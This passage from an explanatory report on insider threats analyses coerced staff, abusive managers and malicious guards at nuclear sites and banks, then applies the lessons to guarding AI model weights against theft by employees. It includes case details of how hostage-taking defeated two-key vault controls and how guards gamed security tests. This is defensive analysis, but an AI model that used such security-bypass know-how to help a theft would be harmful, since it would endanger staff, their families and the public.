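Analysts could also test whether protection is still adequate when any one check fails. For the clerk, they would calculate the chance of detection three times, assuming in turn that the supervisor, the colleague or the searcher is an accomplice. The lowest result is 60 percent, when the searcher is the accomplice. If the site required at least 70 percent, it could reach that by raising the supervisor's chance of noticing the visit from 20 to 40 percent. Making the colleague more alert would not be enough, because the chance of detection would still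 be 68 percent if the colleague were the accomplice. The test also covers a colleague who isn't part of the plot but looks away, as some workers at Elektrokhimpribor did. It doesn't cover accomplices who disable two checks at once.

Bunn and Sagan recommend red teams, whose members act as adversaries, to work out how groups of insiders might steal material and to find affordable ways to stop them. A red team can concentrate on the combinations of insiders that look most promising to a thief, and may think of some that do not appear in any access list. But its members would then know the site's weaknesses better than almost anyone else, so Bunn and Sagan want especially strict reviews and monitoring of the people who know most about how a site protects itself against insiders.

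## Insiders forced to act, and threats to their families

A coerced insider is someone an adversary forces to act, for example by blackmail or by threatening relatives or holding them hostage. Unlike a conspirator, the adversary does not need to find a willing colleague, so the coerced insider may be among the most loyal people on the site.

### Why trust gives no protection

Operators screen applicants, reassess staff and ask colleagues to report odd behaviour because they expect a motive to leave traces, such as debts or a grudge. An employee whose family is seized had no motive before then, so even a review that combines warning signs from every department will find none.

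The IAEA lists coercion among the motives of insiders, alongside money, ideology, revenge and ego. It asks screeners to look for circumstances that would make a person easy to coerce. Such screening can help against blackmail, because a blackmailer usually needs something to exploit, such as a secret, but it does little against hostage-taking, which could be used against anyone with a family.

Coercion also undermines the two-person rule, which relies on the two partners being unlikely to turn against the site together. A gang that can seize one worker's family may be able to seize both partners' families on the same night, and better staff screening doesn't change its chances of doing so.

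### The Northern Bank robbery

In December 2004 robbers took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank's headquarters in Belfast. The vault opened only if two keyholders worked together. On the evening of Sunday 19 December, armed men went to the homes of Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and Chris Ward, a supervisor, who were the keyholders for the next day's late shift. The homes were about 20 miles apart, according to the official commission's report, which The Irish Times excerpted under the title *International Monitoring Commission*.

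The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports what the prosecution told the court about that night. The gang came to McMullan's house posing as police officers with news of an accident. They put a gun to his head, asked where the panic buttons were, and told him to forget a lecture on kidnapping he had attended the week before. They drove his wife away and threatened to kill her if he disobeyed. Other gang members stayed with Ward's family.

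Both men went to work on Monday as instructed, carrying phones so that the gang could reach them. McMullan testified that he sent staff home early so that the two could empty the vault, according to the Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears*. Early that evening Ward carried out a bag of cash and handed it over at a bus stop. A van then collected the rest in two loads. About 20 hours had passed since the gang arrived at the keyholders' homes.

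Some of what is known about the bank's security comes from Ward's barrister, Arthur Harvey, who had an interest in showing that other people could have helped the gang. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told* reports his claims. News Sniffer's *26m bank trial shown CCTV footage*, a stored copy of a BBC report, describes the cameras.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
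| Two keyholders for the vault | It worked as designed, but the gang controlled both |
| Secrecy about who held the keys | The rota hung on a door where 35 to 40 staff, cleaners and delivery workers could see it, according to Harvey |
| Panic alarm | Nobody had connected it, according to Harvey |
| Colleagues as witnesses | McMullan had the authority to send them home |
| Control of vehicles | The gang's van looked like a security van and got in |
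| Cameras | They recorded almost the whole day, but police could not retrieve some important images for at least two months |

The two-key rule still made the robbery harder. The gang had to take over two households and control both for a day. That helps explain why it may have needed as many as 20 people, the figure in The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in £26.5m Northern Bank robbery*. The bank could also cancel part of its loss. It announced that it would withdraw its banknotes and issue new ones, according to a government statement archived by CAIN. A nuclear site cannot do this, because stolen plutonium keeps its value after the owner announces the theft.

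### The trial of Chris Ward

Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement. Police later suspected that Ward had been part of the plot and that the hostage-taking at his home was a sham. The prosecution's main evidence was that he had changed the rota on the Friday to put himself on shift with McMullan. Prosecutors also suggested that his trip to a jeweller's that Monday, to pick up a Christmas present, was surprising for a man under pressure.

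The case collapsed in October 2008. Disputes about the rota had emerged during the trial, and the prosecution offered no further evidence, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*. The judge called that decision "fully justified and proper" and found Ward not guilty on all counts. The bank said that day that the crime remained unsolved.

The trial shows how hard it is to tell a coerced insider from a willing one afterwards. Both open the vault and try to look normal, whether to protect the plot or a family. An errand to a jeweller's fits either explanation. Employees who know they may be prosecuted for what they did under threat also have another reason to fear reporting it.

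### An employee who told a supervisor

In May 2008 another Belfast gang tried a similar method against Brinks Ireland, a company that transports and stores cash. In *Clarke & Anor, R v*, the trial judge, McCloskey (2010), summarized the evidence in a form that both sides accepted.

Masked men woke a team leader at about 2:10 a.m. and took away his partner and their four-year-old son. They ordered him to speak to only one colleague, who was to leave cash from a van near the depot, and gave him a bullet to show if the colleague hesitated. He was the first to arrive at work. When a vault supervisor came in, he told the supervisor everything, then spent the day in the managing director's office. His partner and son eventually realized that their captors had gone, and escaped.

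The indictment alleged that the gang still got £85,000, about one three-hundredth of the Northern Bank loss. The report to the supervisor may not explain the whole difference, because this gang wanted the contents of a van and had not named a sum. But once the supervisor knew, the company could decide what to do, whereas at the Northern Bank only the two men under threat knew.

Catching the robbers does not always recover what they stole. In February 2006 a gang kidnapped the manager of a Securitas cash depot in Kent, England, along with his family, and forced him to let them in overnight. The gang, which also had inside agents, held his staff at gunpoint and took almost £53 million. Kent Police solved the case, but more than £30 million was still missing 20 years later.

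### What RAND found in 1980

Reinstedt and Westbury (1980), in *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs*, looked for such patterns on behalf of Sandia. There had been almost no crime against American nuclear sites, so they studied 121 burglaries, robberies and frauds that resembled possible nuclear crimes. The 1990 study of insider crime later drew on this older RAND collection. Forty-five of the cases came from a 1976 study, and the other 76 came mostly from newspapers and journals. Only those 76 had enough detail to study coercion.

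One study found eight crimes in which criminals coerced an employee. In five of them, the criminals threatened or held the employee's family. In two, they strapped explosives to a bank manager, and in the other they beat a naval officer to get the combination of a payroll safe. Three-quarters of the attempts succeeded. One failed because an employee questioned a manager who was asking for money under duress.

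Nearly all the victims were presidents, managers or owners who could have their orders carried out, so the company usually complied even when it knew about the crime. Reinstedt and Westbury saw no reason to expect a security clearance to hold up better than company loyalty when an employee's wife or children are in danger.

In October 1979, a gunman held a bank president's family overnight in Arlington, Texas. In the morning he sent the president alone to fetch $250,000 from the vault and threatened to shoot the president's wife if he did not return within 35 minutes. The president returned with the money, and police did not catch the gunman.

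Eight cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. If six of eight attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. Newspapers may also be less likely to cover an attempt that fails early. The researchers counted coerced employees as insiders, and the eight cases made up about a fifth of their 39 insider crimes. The share of insider crimes in this collection therefore includes crimes that employees were forced to take part in.

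### Evidence from the nuclear industry

No publicly known theft of nuclear material has involved hostages. Bunn and Sagan's main example of coercion is the Northern Bank robbery, and they mention coercion in a nuclear theft only as a possibility. They note that Chechen terrorists commonly kidnapped people to force their relatives to act. Fear kept some people quiet in the cases Camp and Williams studied, so weaker forms of coercion may have played a part at nuclear sites.

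The best-known warning comes from Belgium. In November 2015, police investigating the Paris attacks found hours of secretly recorded video of the home of a senior official at the nuclear research centre in Mol. Prosecutors confirmed the find in February 2016. Many people suspected a plan to obtain radioactive material by kidnapping the official or a relative, but the authorities did not publicly establish one. The interior minister, Jan Jambon, told parliament that the threat was to the official, not to nuclear facilities.

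That distinction would make sense if the attackers wanted to harm the official, but much less if they wanted to use the official's access, because a threat to the person would then be the first step in an attack on the site. The video proves that somebody connected with a terrorist network took an interest in a nuclear employee's home, but not what they wanted or whether the official could have given it to them.

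The lack of nuclear hostage cases is only mildly reassuring. Few nuclear thefts are known, and most of the known thieves already had the access they needed. Hostage-taking is more useful to outsiders who lack access, and they have rarely tried to steal nuclear material by any method.

### Duress signals

A duress signal is a hidden call for help, such as a special code that opens a door normally but also alerts the guards. It works only if the employee dares to use it. Suppose half of coerced employees would send the signal, and the security staff would receive and understand it 80 percent of the time. The chance of an alarm is then 40 percent. With two coerced employees who decide independently, it rises to 64 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). But they may not decide independently, because each would be risking the other's family as well. If they always make the same choice, the second employee raises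 the chance of an alarm only slightly.

The Northern Bank gang had anticipated an alarm, and asked about panic buttons and the kidnapping lecture. Sites therefore need to change and test their secret signals regularly. Testing would also reveal an alarm that nobody had connected. If guards rush in visibly, the hostage-takers may find out, so an employee is more likely to use a signal that quietly blocks the material from leaving while police look for the family.

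### Time locks

A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set time, no matter who tries to open it. A one-hour delay would have defeated the Arlington gunman's 35-minute deadline. It would have mattered much less in Belfast, where the gang waited almost a full day and used normal working hours. Time locks are therefore most useful against raids at night, such as the one in Kent. They can also protect staff if criminals know that employees can't open the door early, even under threat.

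Locks at a nuclear site have to be opened when people need to work with the material. Safety may also require an emergency override, which makes whoever controls it a target for coercion. A locked store does not protect against a coerced employee who already works beside equipment that a saboteur wants damaged.

### Approval from a distant site

An operator can require someone far away to approve each opening, so that a gang has to coerce that person at the same time as the local staff. If a gang can take over one household unnoticed 80 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, it succeeds against both local keyholders 64 percent of the time. Adding one known approver in another city lowers that only to 51 percent.

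Hiding the approver's identity helps more. If any of ten people could be on duty and the gang can't tell which, its best plan is to take over the households of both keyholders and of four or five of the ten possible approvers. That plan would succeed only about 10 percent of the time (0.8⁶ × 4/10 with four approvers).

This protection disappears if the approver agrees to anything that sounds routine, because a coerced manager can make a convincing request. The approver needs independent information, such as a schedule of planned movements, and the power to refuse requests that don't match it.

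The approver may also learn about the hostages and give in, as companies in the RAND collection usually did. A bank can reasonably pay to save a life because it loses only money, but releasing enough material for a bomb could endanger far more people. An operator should therefore decide in advance, with the police and the regulator, that it will not release the material in response to a threat to hostages. If criminals know about this rule, they may also have less reason to take hostages, though applying it would be painful.

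### Hiding who holds authority

Criminals can coerce the right person only if they know who that is. At the Northern Bank, according to the prosecution, the rota for Monday's shift was not final until Friday afternoon, yet the gang chose the right two homes on Sunday. Assigning keyholders at random at the start of a shift would leave no time to seize their families beforehand. Following the IAEA's advice to restrict sensitive information to those who need it would also make keyholders harder to identify.

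Keyholders' identities are hard to keep secret. Colleagues have to know whom to ask, job titles reveal a good deal, and a willing insider can pass on the rest. Secrecy might also lead a gang that knows only the pool of possible keyholders to threaten more families. The operator would need both secrecy and a control that still works when one or two keyholders are under threat.

### Support for threatened staff

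In September 2004, three months before the Belfast robbery, somebody approached a bank employee in a pub and asked about the cash centre. The employee told the police only after the robbery, according to Harvey. A report at the time might not have prevented the crime, but it would have given the bank a reason to check its alarms and take down the rota.

The IAEA wants security awareness programmes to encourage staff to report intimidation, and suggests that operators offer help to employees with financial, medical or psychological problems. These measures are most useful against blackmail, which may develop over weeks and leave the victim free to ask for help. A hostage-taker may give the victim only hours to act and may listen to every call. Staff therefore need to know beforehand whom they can tell at work, as the Brinks employee told the vault supervisor, and what will happen to their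 family if they do.

Reporting a threat can also harm the employee. The IAEA says that operators might temporarily reduce the access of people whose trustworthiness assessment changes because of personal circumstances. This partly protects someone under threat, because a blackmailer gains little from a person who can no longer open the vault. But if reduced access also means losing pay or responsibility, or being seen as a suspect, staff may hide the threat. An operator can reduce that risk by guaranteeing the person's pay and a way back to the job, and by protecting the family before it asks whether the employee is telling the truth.

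## Managers, officials and guards who can override protection

Criminals who coerce an employee gain only the powers of that employee's job. A senior manager has wider powers, such as approving an exception or telling staff to stop asking questions, and colleagues usually see these acts as routine. Guards also have unusual powers because the rest of the protection depends on them.

### Why authority can matter more than access

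Authority can let an insider change the rules about who has access. In the IAEA's example, a headquarters manager issues a counterfeit delivery order and never has to touch the material because honest staff move it.

Suppose three employees handle an order in turn. Each would question a strange order from an unknown sender 90 percent of the time, but one from a senior manager only 20 percent of the time. If they decide independently, all three would let through an outsider's forged order 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and the manager's order 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

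Managers can also waive rules. Norman (2004) argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* that the most dedicated workers defeat security measures that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. A manager under the same pressure can make the exception official, so that it applies to everyone and a reviewer who checks the records will find nothing out of order.

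A manager may also deal with a worrying colleague by moving them elsewhere. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studied the Fort Hood shooting, described how this happened with the gunman, Nidal Hasan, in *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Hasan's superiors transferred him to Fort Hood because he was a problem, and the officer who arranged it told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst." The Army had only 83 percent of the medical officers it needed, which made it hard to dismiss one. The transfer put a dangerous man among people who knew less about him, and this required no malice from anyone involved.

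### A. Q. Khan and the Pakistani state

Abdul Qadeer Khan was an insider in both the Netherlands and Pakistan. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering company that served the European enrichment consortium Urenco, and he took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

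Khan had access in the Netherlands, but he gained authority in Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta from 1976. The government later named the laboratory after him. Between the late 1980s and 2003, he and a network of foreign suppliers provided centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as well as a bomb design to Libya.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001 but made him a government adviser, and his network kept supplying Libya. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said the government had not authorized the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan spent five years under house arrest.

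According to Pakistan's government, Khan abused the autonomy that a secret programme had given him. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. The government denied this. Both had reasons to mislead, because the government risked sanctions and Khan wanted to clear his name. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

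Others in the state probably knew something, since centrifuges are bulky, the army guarded the laboratory, and Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea in the same period. But much of the equipment for Libya came from workshops outside Pakistan, where the army would have had less chance to see it, and members of the network made private profits. Officials may therefore have known about one customer and not another.

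If the army approved a sale, Khan was carrying out a secret policy, and no control at the laboratory could have stopped him. If it did not, the people responsible for security either failed to notice what their director was sending abroad or did not feel able to challenge a national hero. Stopping Khan would have required an independent institution with the power to refuse him.

### Guards as thieves and assassins

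Guards know the patrols and the alarms, often work at night, and may carry weapons. Bunn and Sagan quote a senior Russian nuclear security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries". They also report that guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites in the RAND collection of insider crimes.

That figure shows that thieves among the guards are common enough for a site to plan for them, but not that a guard is more likely than another employee to steal. That depends on how many of the staff are guards. If guards make up 10 percent of the staff and commit 41 percent of the thefts, each guard is about six times as likely to steal as any other employee. If they make up 41 percent of the staff, as they might at an armoured-car company, they are no more likely to steal than anyone else.

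Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, was killed by her own guards after she overrode security advice. In June 1984 she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Death threats followed, and officials added guards at her home. The officer in charge of her security later said that the changes were meant to stop an attack from outside, and that nobody had expected one inside the house.

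Other officials suggested placing Sikh bodyguards only on the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards shot her dead. Beant Singh was a longtime bodyguard and her favourite, and Satwant Singh was one of the guards added to the force. According to Sagan in the Stanford discussion, they arranged to be on duty together.

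Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. But the officials' proposal also had a serious flaw, because it would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. A rule for all guards, such as random assignment at the start of each shift, would have avoided singling out anyone's religion and made it harder for the two men to arrange a shift together, though either could still have acted alone.

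Bunn and Sagan also report that Musharraf survived at least two assassination attempts by Pakistani military personnel working with al-Qaeda. In 2011 the principal guard of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official, killed him after seven years with the family.

### Robert Hanssen, the investigator as insider

A spy who works as an investigator can monitor the search for him. Robert Hanssen began spying in November 1979, three years after joining the FBI, and continued intermittently until his arrest in February 2001, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). He was then two months from mandatory retirement. He searched the FBI's files for his own name, which could tell him whether anyone suspected him.

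Hanssen's superiors had several warnings. Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier* reports that he disclosed classified information to a Soviet defector in 1987. Colleagues tried informally to restrict his access, but nobody documented the breach. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found an unexplained $5,000 in a drawer, and a supervisor dismissed the report. By early 1992 Hanssen headed a unit dealing with economic espionage.

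The inspector general made 21 recommendations after the Robert Hanssen case. By 2007 the FBI had created a unit to look for spies in its ranks but had not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its employees, according to Fox News' *FBI still vulnerable to moles 6 years after Robert Hanssen arrest* (2007).

### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

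In a shared failure, a single fault defeats all the backups at once. Sagan, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, compares guards to aircraft engines. An extra engine may keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Likewise, an extra guard may be the one who lets the attackers in.

Another concern is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Sagan's remaining concern is overconfidence. He argues that engineers launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather in 1986 partly because they trusted a backup seal, and the cold disabled both seals. A site with a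 large guard force might similarly take risks elsewhere.

The risk of having a malicious guard grows almost in proportion to the size of the force. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, 10 guards have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^10), and 100 guards have about a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.999^100). Turnover raises the risk further. A force of 100 that replaces 10 people a year employs 300 over 20 years, with a 26 percent chance that at least one is malicious. Sagan made the general point to Stanford News (2017) that events unlikely on any given day become likely over time.

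A larger force also stops more outsiders, so designers have to compare the two effects. Suppose a site has a 1 percent chance of an outside attack over some period, and a malicious guard, if there is one, has a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

| Guards | Chance of stopping an outside attack | Risk from outsiders | Risk from a malicious guard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
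| 20 | 85% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| 40 | 95% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.48% | 0.49% |

In this example, going from 10 to 20 guards nearly halves the risk, and going from 40 to 100 doubles it. But if an outside attack is ten times as likely, the total risk falls from about 4 percent with 10 guards to 0.6 percent with 100, and the largest force is the safest.

### Replies to Sagan

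The most detailed reply came from Matthew Bunn, later Sagan's co-author, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Bunn accepts that guards affect one another's performance and adds that sites in a hurry may overwork the guards they have or hire new ones with weaker background checks. Interviews with guards at some American plants suggested that both were happening.

Bunn also argues that a larger force can control its own members better. With enough people, a site can apply a two-person rule to critical guard duties, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. If such a rule cut a malicious guard's chance of success in the example from 5 percent to 1 percent, the total risk with 100 guards would fall from 0.49 percent to about 0.1 percent, well below the risk with any smaller force in the table. One turncoat also matters less in a fight if there are 20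 guards instead of five. Guards in a larger force may also be more willing to fight, since guards who expect to lose may run away.

Sagan and Bunn disagree about shirking partly because they calculate its effect differently. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each additional guard. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, the two methods give very different results.

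| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that a sixth guard makes the others useless. This is a good objection to the collapse to zero, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the curve, because these sites are attacked so rarely that managers have little chance to discover a mistake. Bunn concedes that no public data show the curve's true shape.

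Other critics question the comparison with machines. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of backups. According to Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, Apostolakis doubts that extra guards are backups, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone.

Ghaffarzadegan also simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. As the force grew, malicious insiders made security worse, but overconfidence alone did not. Shirking mainly wasted guards and made the insider problem worse. The simulation holds the site's capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grows, so it does not test Bunn's argument that a larger force can supervise itself better. Its most useful lesson is that a site should expand supervision along with the force.

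### When the people tested control the evidence

Bunn suggested settling the question with data from mock attacks. In the same year, an inspection of the Y-12 weapons plant showed how unreliable such data can be.

On 26 June 2003, Y-12 ran four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but they won all four. The federal manager of the site became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two participating members of the guard force had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors judged the results tainted and unreliable.

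The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating at the Oak Ridge sites since the mid-1980s, under several contractors. They said managers had replaced weaker guards with stronger ones and kept extra armed guards on standby, and guards had disabled the laser sensors that recorded simulated hits. The claim that managers gave three weeks' notice of the targets also came from these interviews. The inspectors considered the witnesses credible but found no documents to support or refute their accounts, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied the allegations.

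The June 2003 incident is therefore much better established than the longer pattern. Both point to the same weakness. The guard contractor helped plan the tests, took part in them and could earn fees that depended on its performance. Such cheating also hides real vulnerabilities, so the site may decide against improvements that an honest test would have shown to be necessary.

Something similar happened after protesters broke into Y-12 in July 2012. The Department of Energy ordered a special inspection that included a written test of the guards' knowledge. Many captains, lieutenants and officers received the test and its answers in advance, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*. The Center for Public Integrity reports that a visiting official discovered this by accident, after noticing a copy in a patrol vehicle.

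The guards' supervisors said they had not noticed the heading that identified the document as a test key. The inspector general found this "not to be credible", according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). The inspector found no evidence of cheating, and having the answers does not prove that the guards meant to use them. But the department had to postpone and rewrite the test.

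### Checks that a superior cannot remove

A control on managers works only if the person who can refuse a request does not depend on the person who makes it. In the example of the counterfeit order, the manager's order got past three subordinates 51 percent of the time. If the site adds a reviewer from a separate chain of command who questions 90 percent of the manager's strange orders, the figure falls to about 5 percent (0.51 × 0.1). Adding a fourth subordinate instead would reduce it only to 41 percent.

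Some approvals should also be impossible for a superior to waive. The site could require the regulator's consent to any exception for the most dangerous material, and design the locks so that a manager's order alone does not open them. An emergency override can let people out without releasing material, and it can automatically alert someone outside the site.

The IAEA suggests inspections, some unannounced, by the operator or by independent teams. Outsiders are more useful for judging senior staff, because internal inspectors may need a good review from the person they are inspecting. At Y-12, the inspector general asked the department to consider whether one contractor should both plan and take part in tests. Bunn wants teams independent of the guards to design any exercises that measure shirking, since guards are unlikely to take the possibility seriously.

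Outside tests are infrequent, however. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* reports that each American power plant faced a mock attack about once every eight years before September 2001 and about once every three years afterwards. A site can prepare for each test and relax until the next, so inspectors also need to make smaller, unannounced checks.

The people who know the defences best need the closest review. The IAEA wants vetting to be more thorough for people with more access and authority, but this is difficult to apply to a site's director, whose own staff would have to start the review. The regulator or another government body therefore has to review the most senior people.

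### Who checks the checkers?

Adding more layers of checkers doesn't solve the problem, because no one checks the person at the top. Checkers can also fail in the same way as the people they check. In Washington, examiners gave the guards who protect the Energy Secretary advance notice of their exams and drilled them on the correct answers, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Sagan's argument about guards applies to inspectors too. Suppose one inspector misses 30 percent of problems. Two who work independently and just as carefully would together miss 9 percent. But if each is less careful because the other is there, and so misses 60 percent, together they would miss 36 percent, more than one careful inspector would miss alone.

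Inspectors are less tempted to rely on each other's work when they have different tasks. One might measure sealed containers while another reviews access records. A third party can also plant errors to test how well the inspectors work, without giving anyone authority over the whole system.

Overseers can also check one another. A regulator can inspect an operator, an inspector general can audit the regulator, and the operator can complain to the inspector general or the legislature about an abusive inspector. Each needs the power to look and report, but not to move material or cancel another's findings. Both discoveries at Y-12 depended on people outside the guard company: a federal manager who compared the results with a prediction, and a visiting official who looked into a patrol car.

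## Protecting AI model weights from insiders

A company that develops AI has many of the same kinds of insiders as a nuclear site: staff with passwords, managers who can approve exceptions, and security teams who know how the defences work. Instead of nuclear material, they could steal model weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up most of an AI model. Computers adjust these numbers during training until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in files, and whoever copies the files can run the model.

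### What a thief gains

Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024), while running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so. Someone who stole the weights would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure of its calculations, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

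The greater danger is losing control over how people use the model. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, check what customers ask for and close the accounts of those who misuse it. A thief who runs the model on other computers escapes the checks. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) says a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

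Some companies publish their model weights for anyone to download, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies after that. A leak of unpublished weights is permanent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

### Nuclear measures that carry over

Of the nuclear measures against insiders, limiting the number of people with access applies best to AI model weights. If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is 86 percent when 2,000 people can copy the weights and about 5 percent when 50 can.

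An AI company can limit insiders' access more easily than a fuel plant can. Workers can't make nuclear fuel without somebody handling uranium, but most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. They can send it questions through an interface that returns only the answers. The exceptions include the engineers who train the model and the administrators of the computers that store it.

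Two-party approval also carries over to model weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that a second employee must approve each request for access to weights. As with the two-person rule, the protection depends on how independent the two employees are. The approver also does not see what happens after approval.

An approver may also stop reading requests carefully. If one employee approves 50 routine requests every working day, a single malicious request in a year is one among about 12,500. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included requiring a reason for each request and granting only temporary access, with the fewest permissions the work needs (Anthropic, 2026). These rules reduce the damage one bad approval can do and let a reviewer compare the stated reason with what the requester did.

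Companies can divide duties much as nuclear sites do. Suppose copying weights out unnoticed takes three permissions: reading the files, opening an outside connection, and deleting the log entries. If a researcher, a network engineer and a security analyst hold one each, a thief among them needs two accomplices, but an engineer on night duty who holds all three to fix faults quickly could act alone. Someone who can change the program that grants permissions may also be able to get all three. Anthropic's 2024 plans therefore included mandatory review of changes to its production code and security-team review of infrastructure changes.

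Monitoring model weights is in some ways easier than monitoring nuclear material. A computer can record every time somebody opens a file, without the measurement errors that complicate uranium accounts. The 2024 plans also include planting fake weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. An alarm from a fake file is far more likely to be genuine than one from software that looks for unusual working hours. But an insider who knows which files are fake will avoid them, so very few people should know.

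### Copying leaves nothing missing

Material accounting cannot detect the copying of model weights, because it reveals a theft only when something is missing. Someone who copies 2 terabytes of weights leaves all 2 terabytes in place, so even a perfect inventory would show no difference.

Even at Luch, an auditor could have discovered Leonid Smirnov's uranium theft by measuring the waste. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company has no discrepancy to find and may learn of the theft only if the thief uses the model openly or somebody confesses.

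Because weights can be copied, police also can't reliably recover them. When police found Smirnov's uranium, they could return it and know that he no longer had it. If they found a drive with stolen weights, they could not be sure it was the only copy. An AI company therefore has to rely much more than a nuclear site does on stopping a theft before it is complete.

### Pathogens as a middle case

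Dangerous bacteria and viruses are an intermediate case between uranium and model weights. As with uranium, a thief has to carry a physical sample out of the laboratory, but a tiny amount is enough because it can be grown into more. Counting vials shows whether one is missing, but not whether someone took a trace from a vial and put it back, or grew an extra vial that never entered the records. Measuring the contents would hardly help, because laboratories routinely use up and replace their stocks.

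The anthrax letters of 2001 show how little an inventory may reveal about misuse by an insider. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, and five people died. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins worked with anthrax legitimately. Investigators genetically linked the letters to a flask of spores he was responsible for, and no missing vial led them to it. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The case is strong evidence that a laboratory can't rely on counting its stock, but weaker evidence that Ivins sent the letters.

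Genetic differences at least gave the investigators a lead, but copies of a model's weights are identical unless the company marks each one. Marking them would help trace a leak but would not prevent it.

### Slowing the copy down

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a company has to monitor the data leaving its systems. RAND notes that the weights of the leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or prevent. A company can therefore limit how fast data may leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic lists such limits first among its notable security controls and says they make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

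The time it takes to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. At 8 bits to the byte, a 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits a second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
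| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

The bandwidth limit delays a thief, as a wall does in physical protection. If the security team needs two hours to confirm an alarm and cut the connection, a thief copying at 10 gigabits a second finishes more than an hour and a half before the cutoff. At 100 megabits a second, the thief has copied only 4.5 percent of the file by then.

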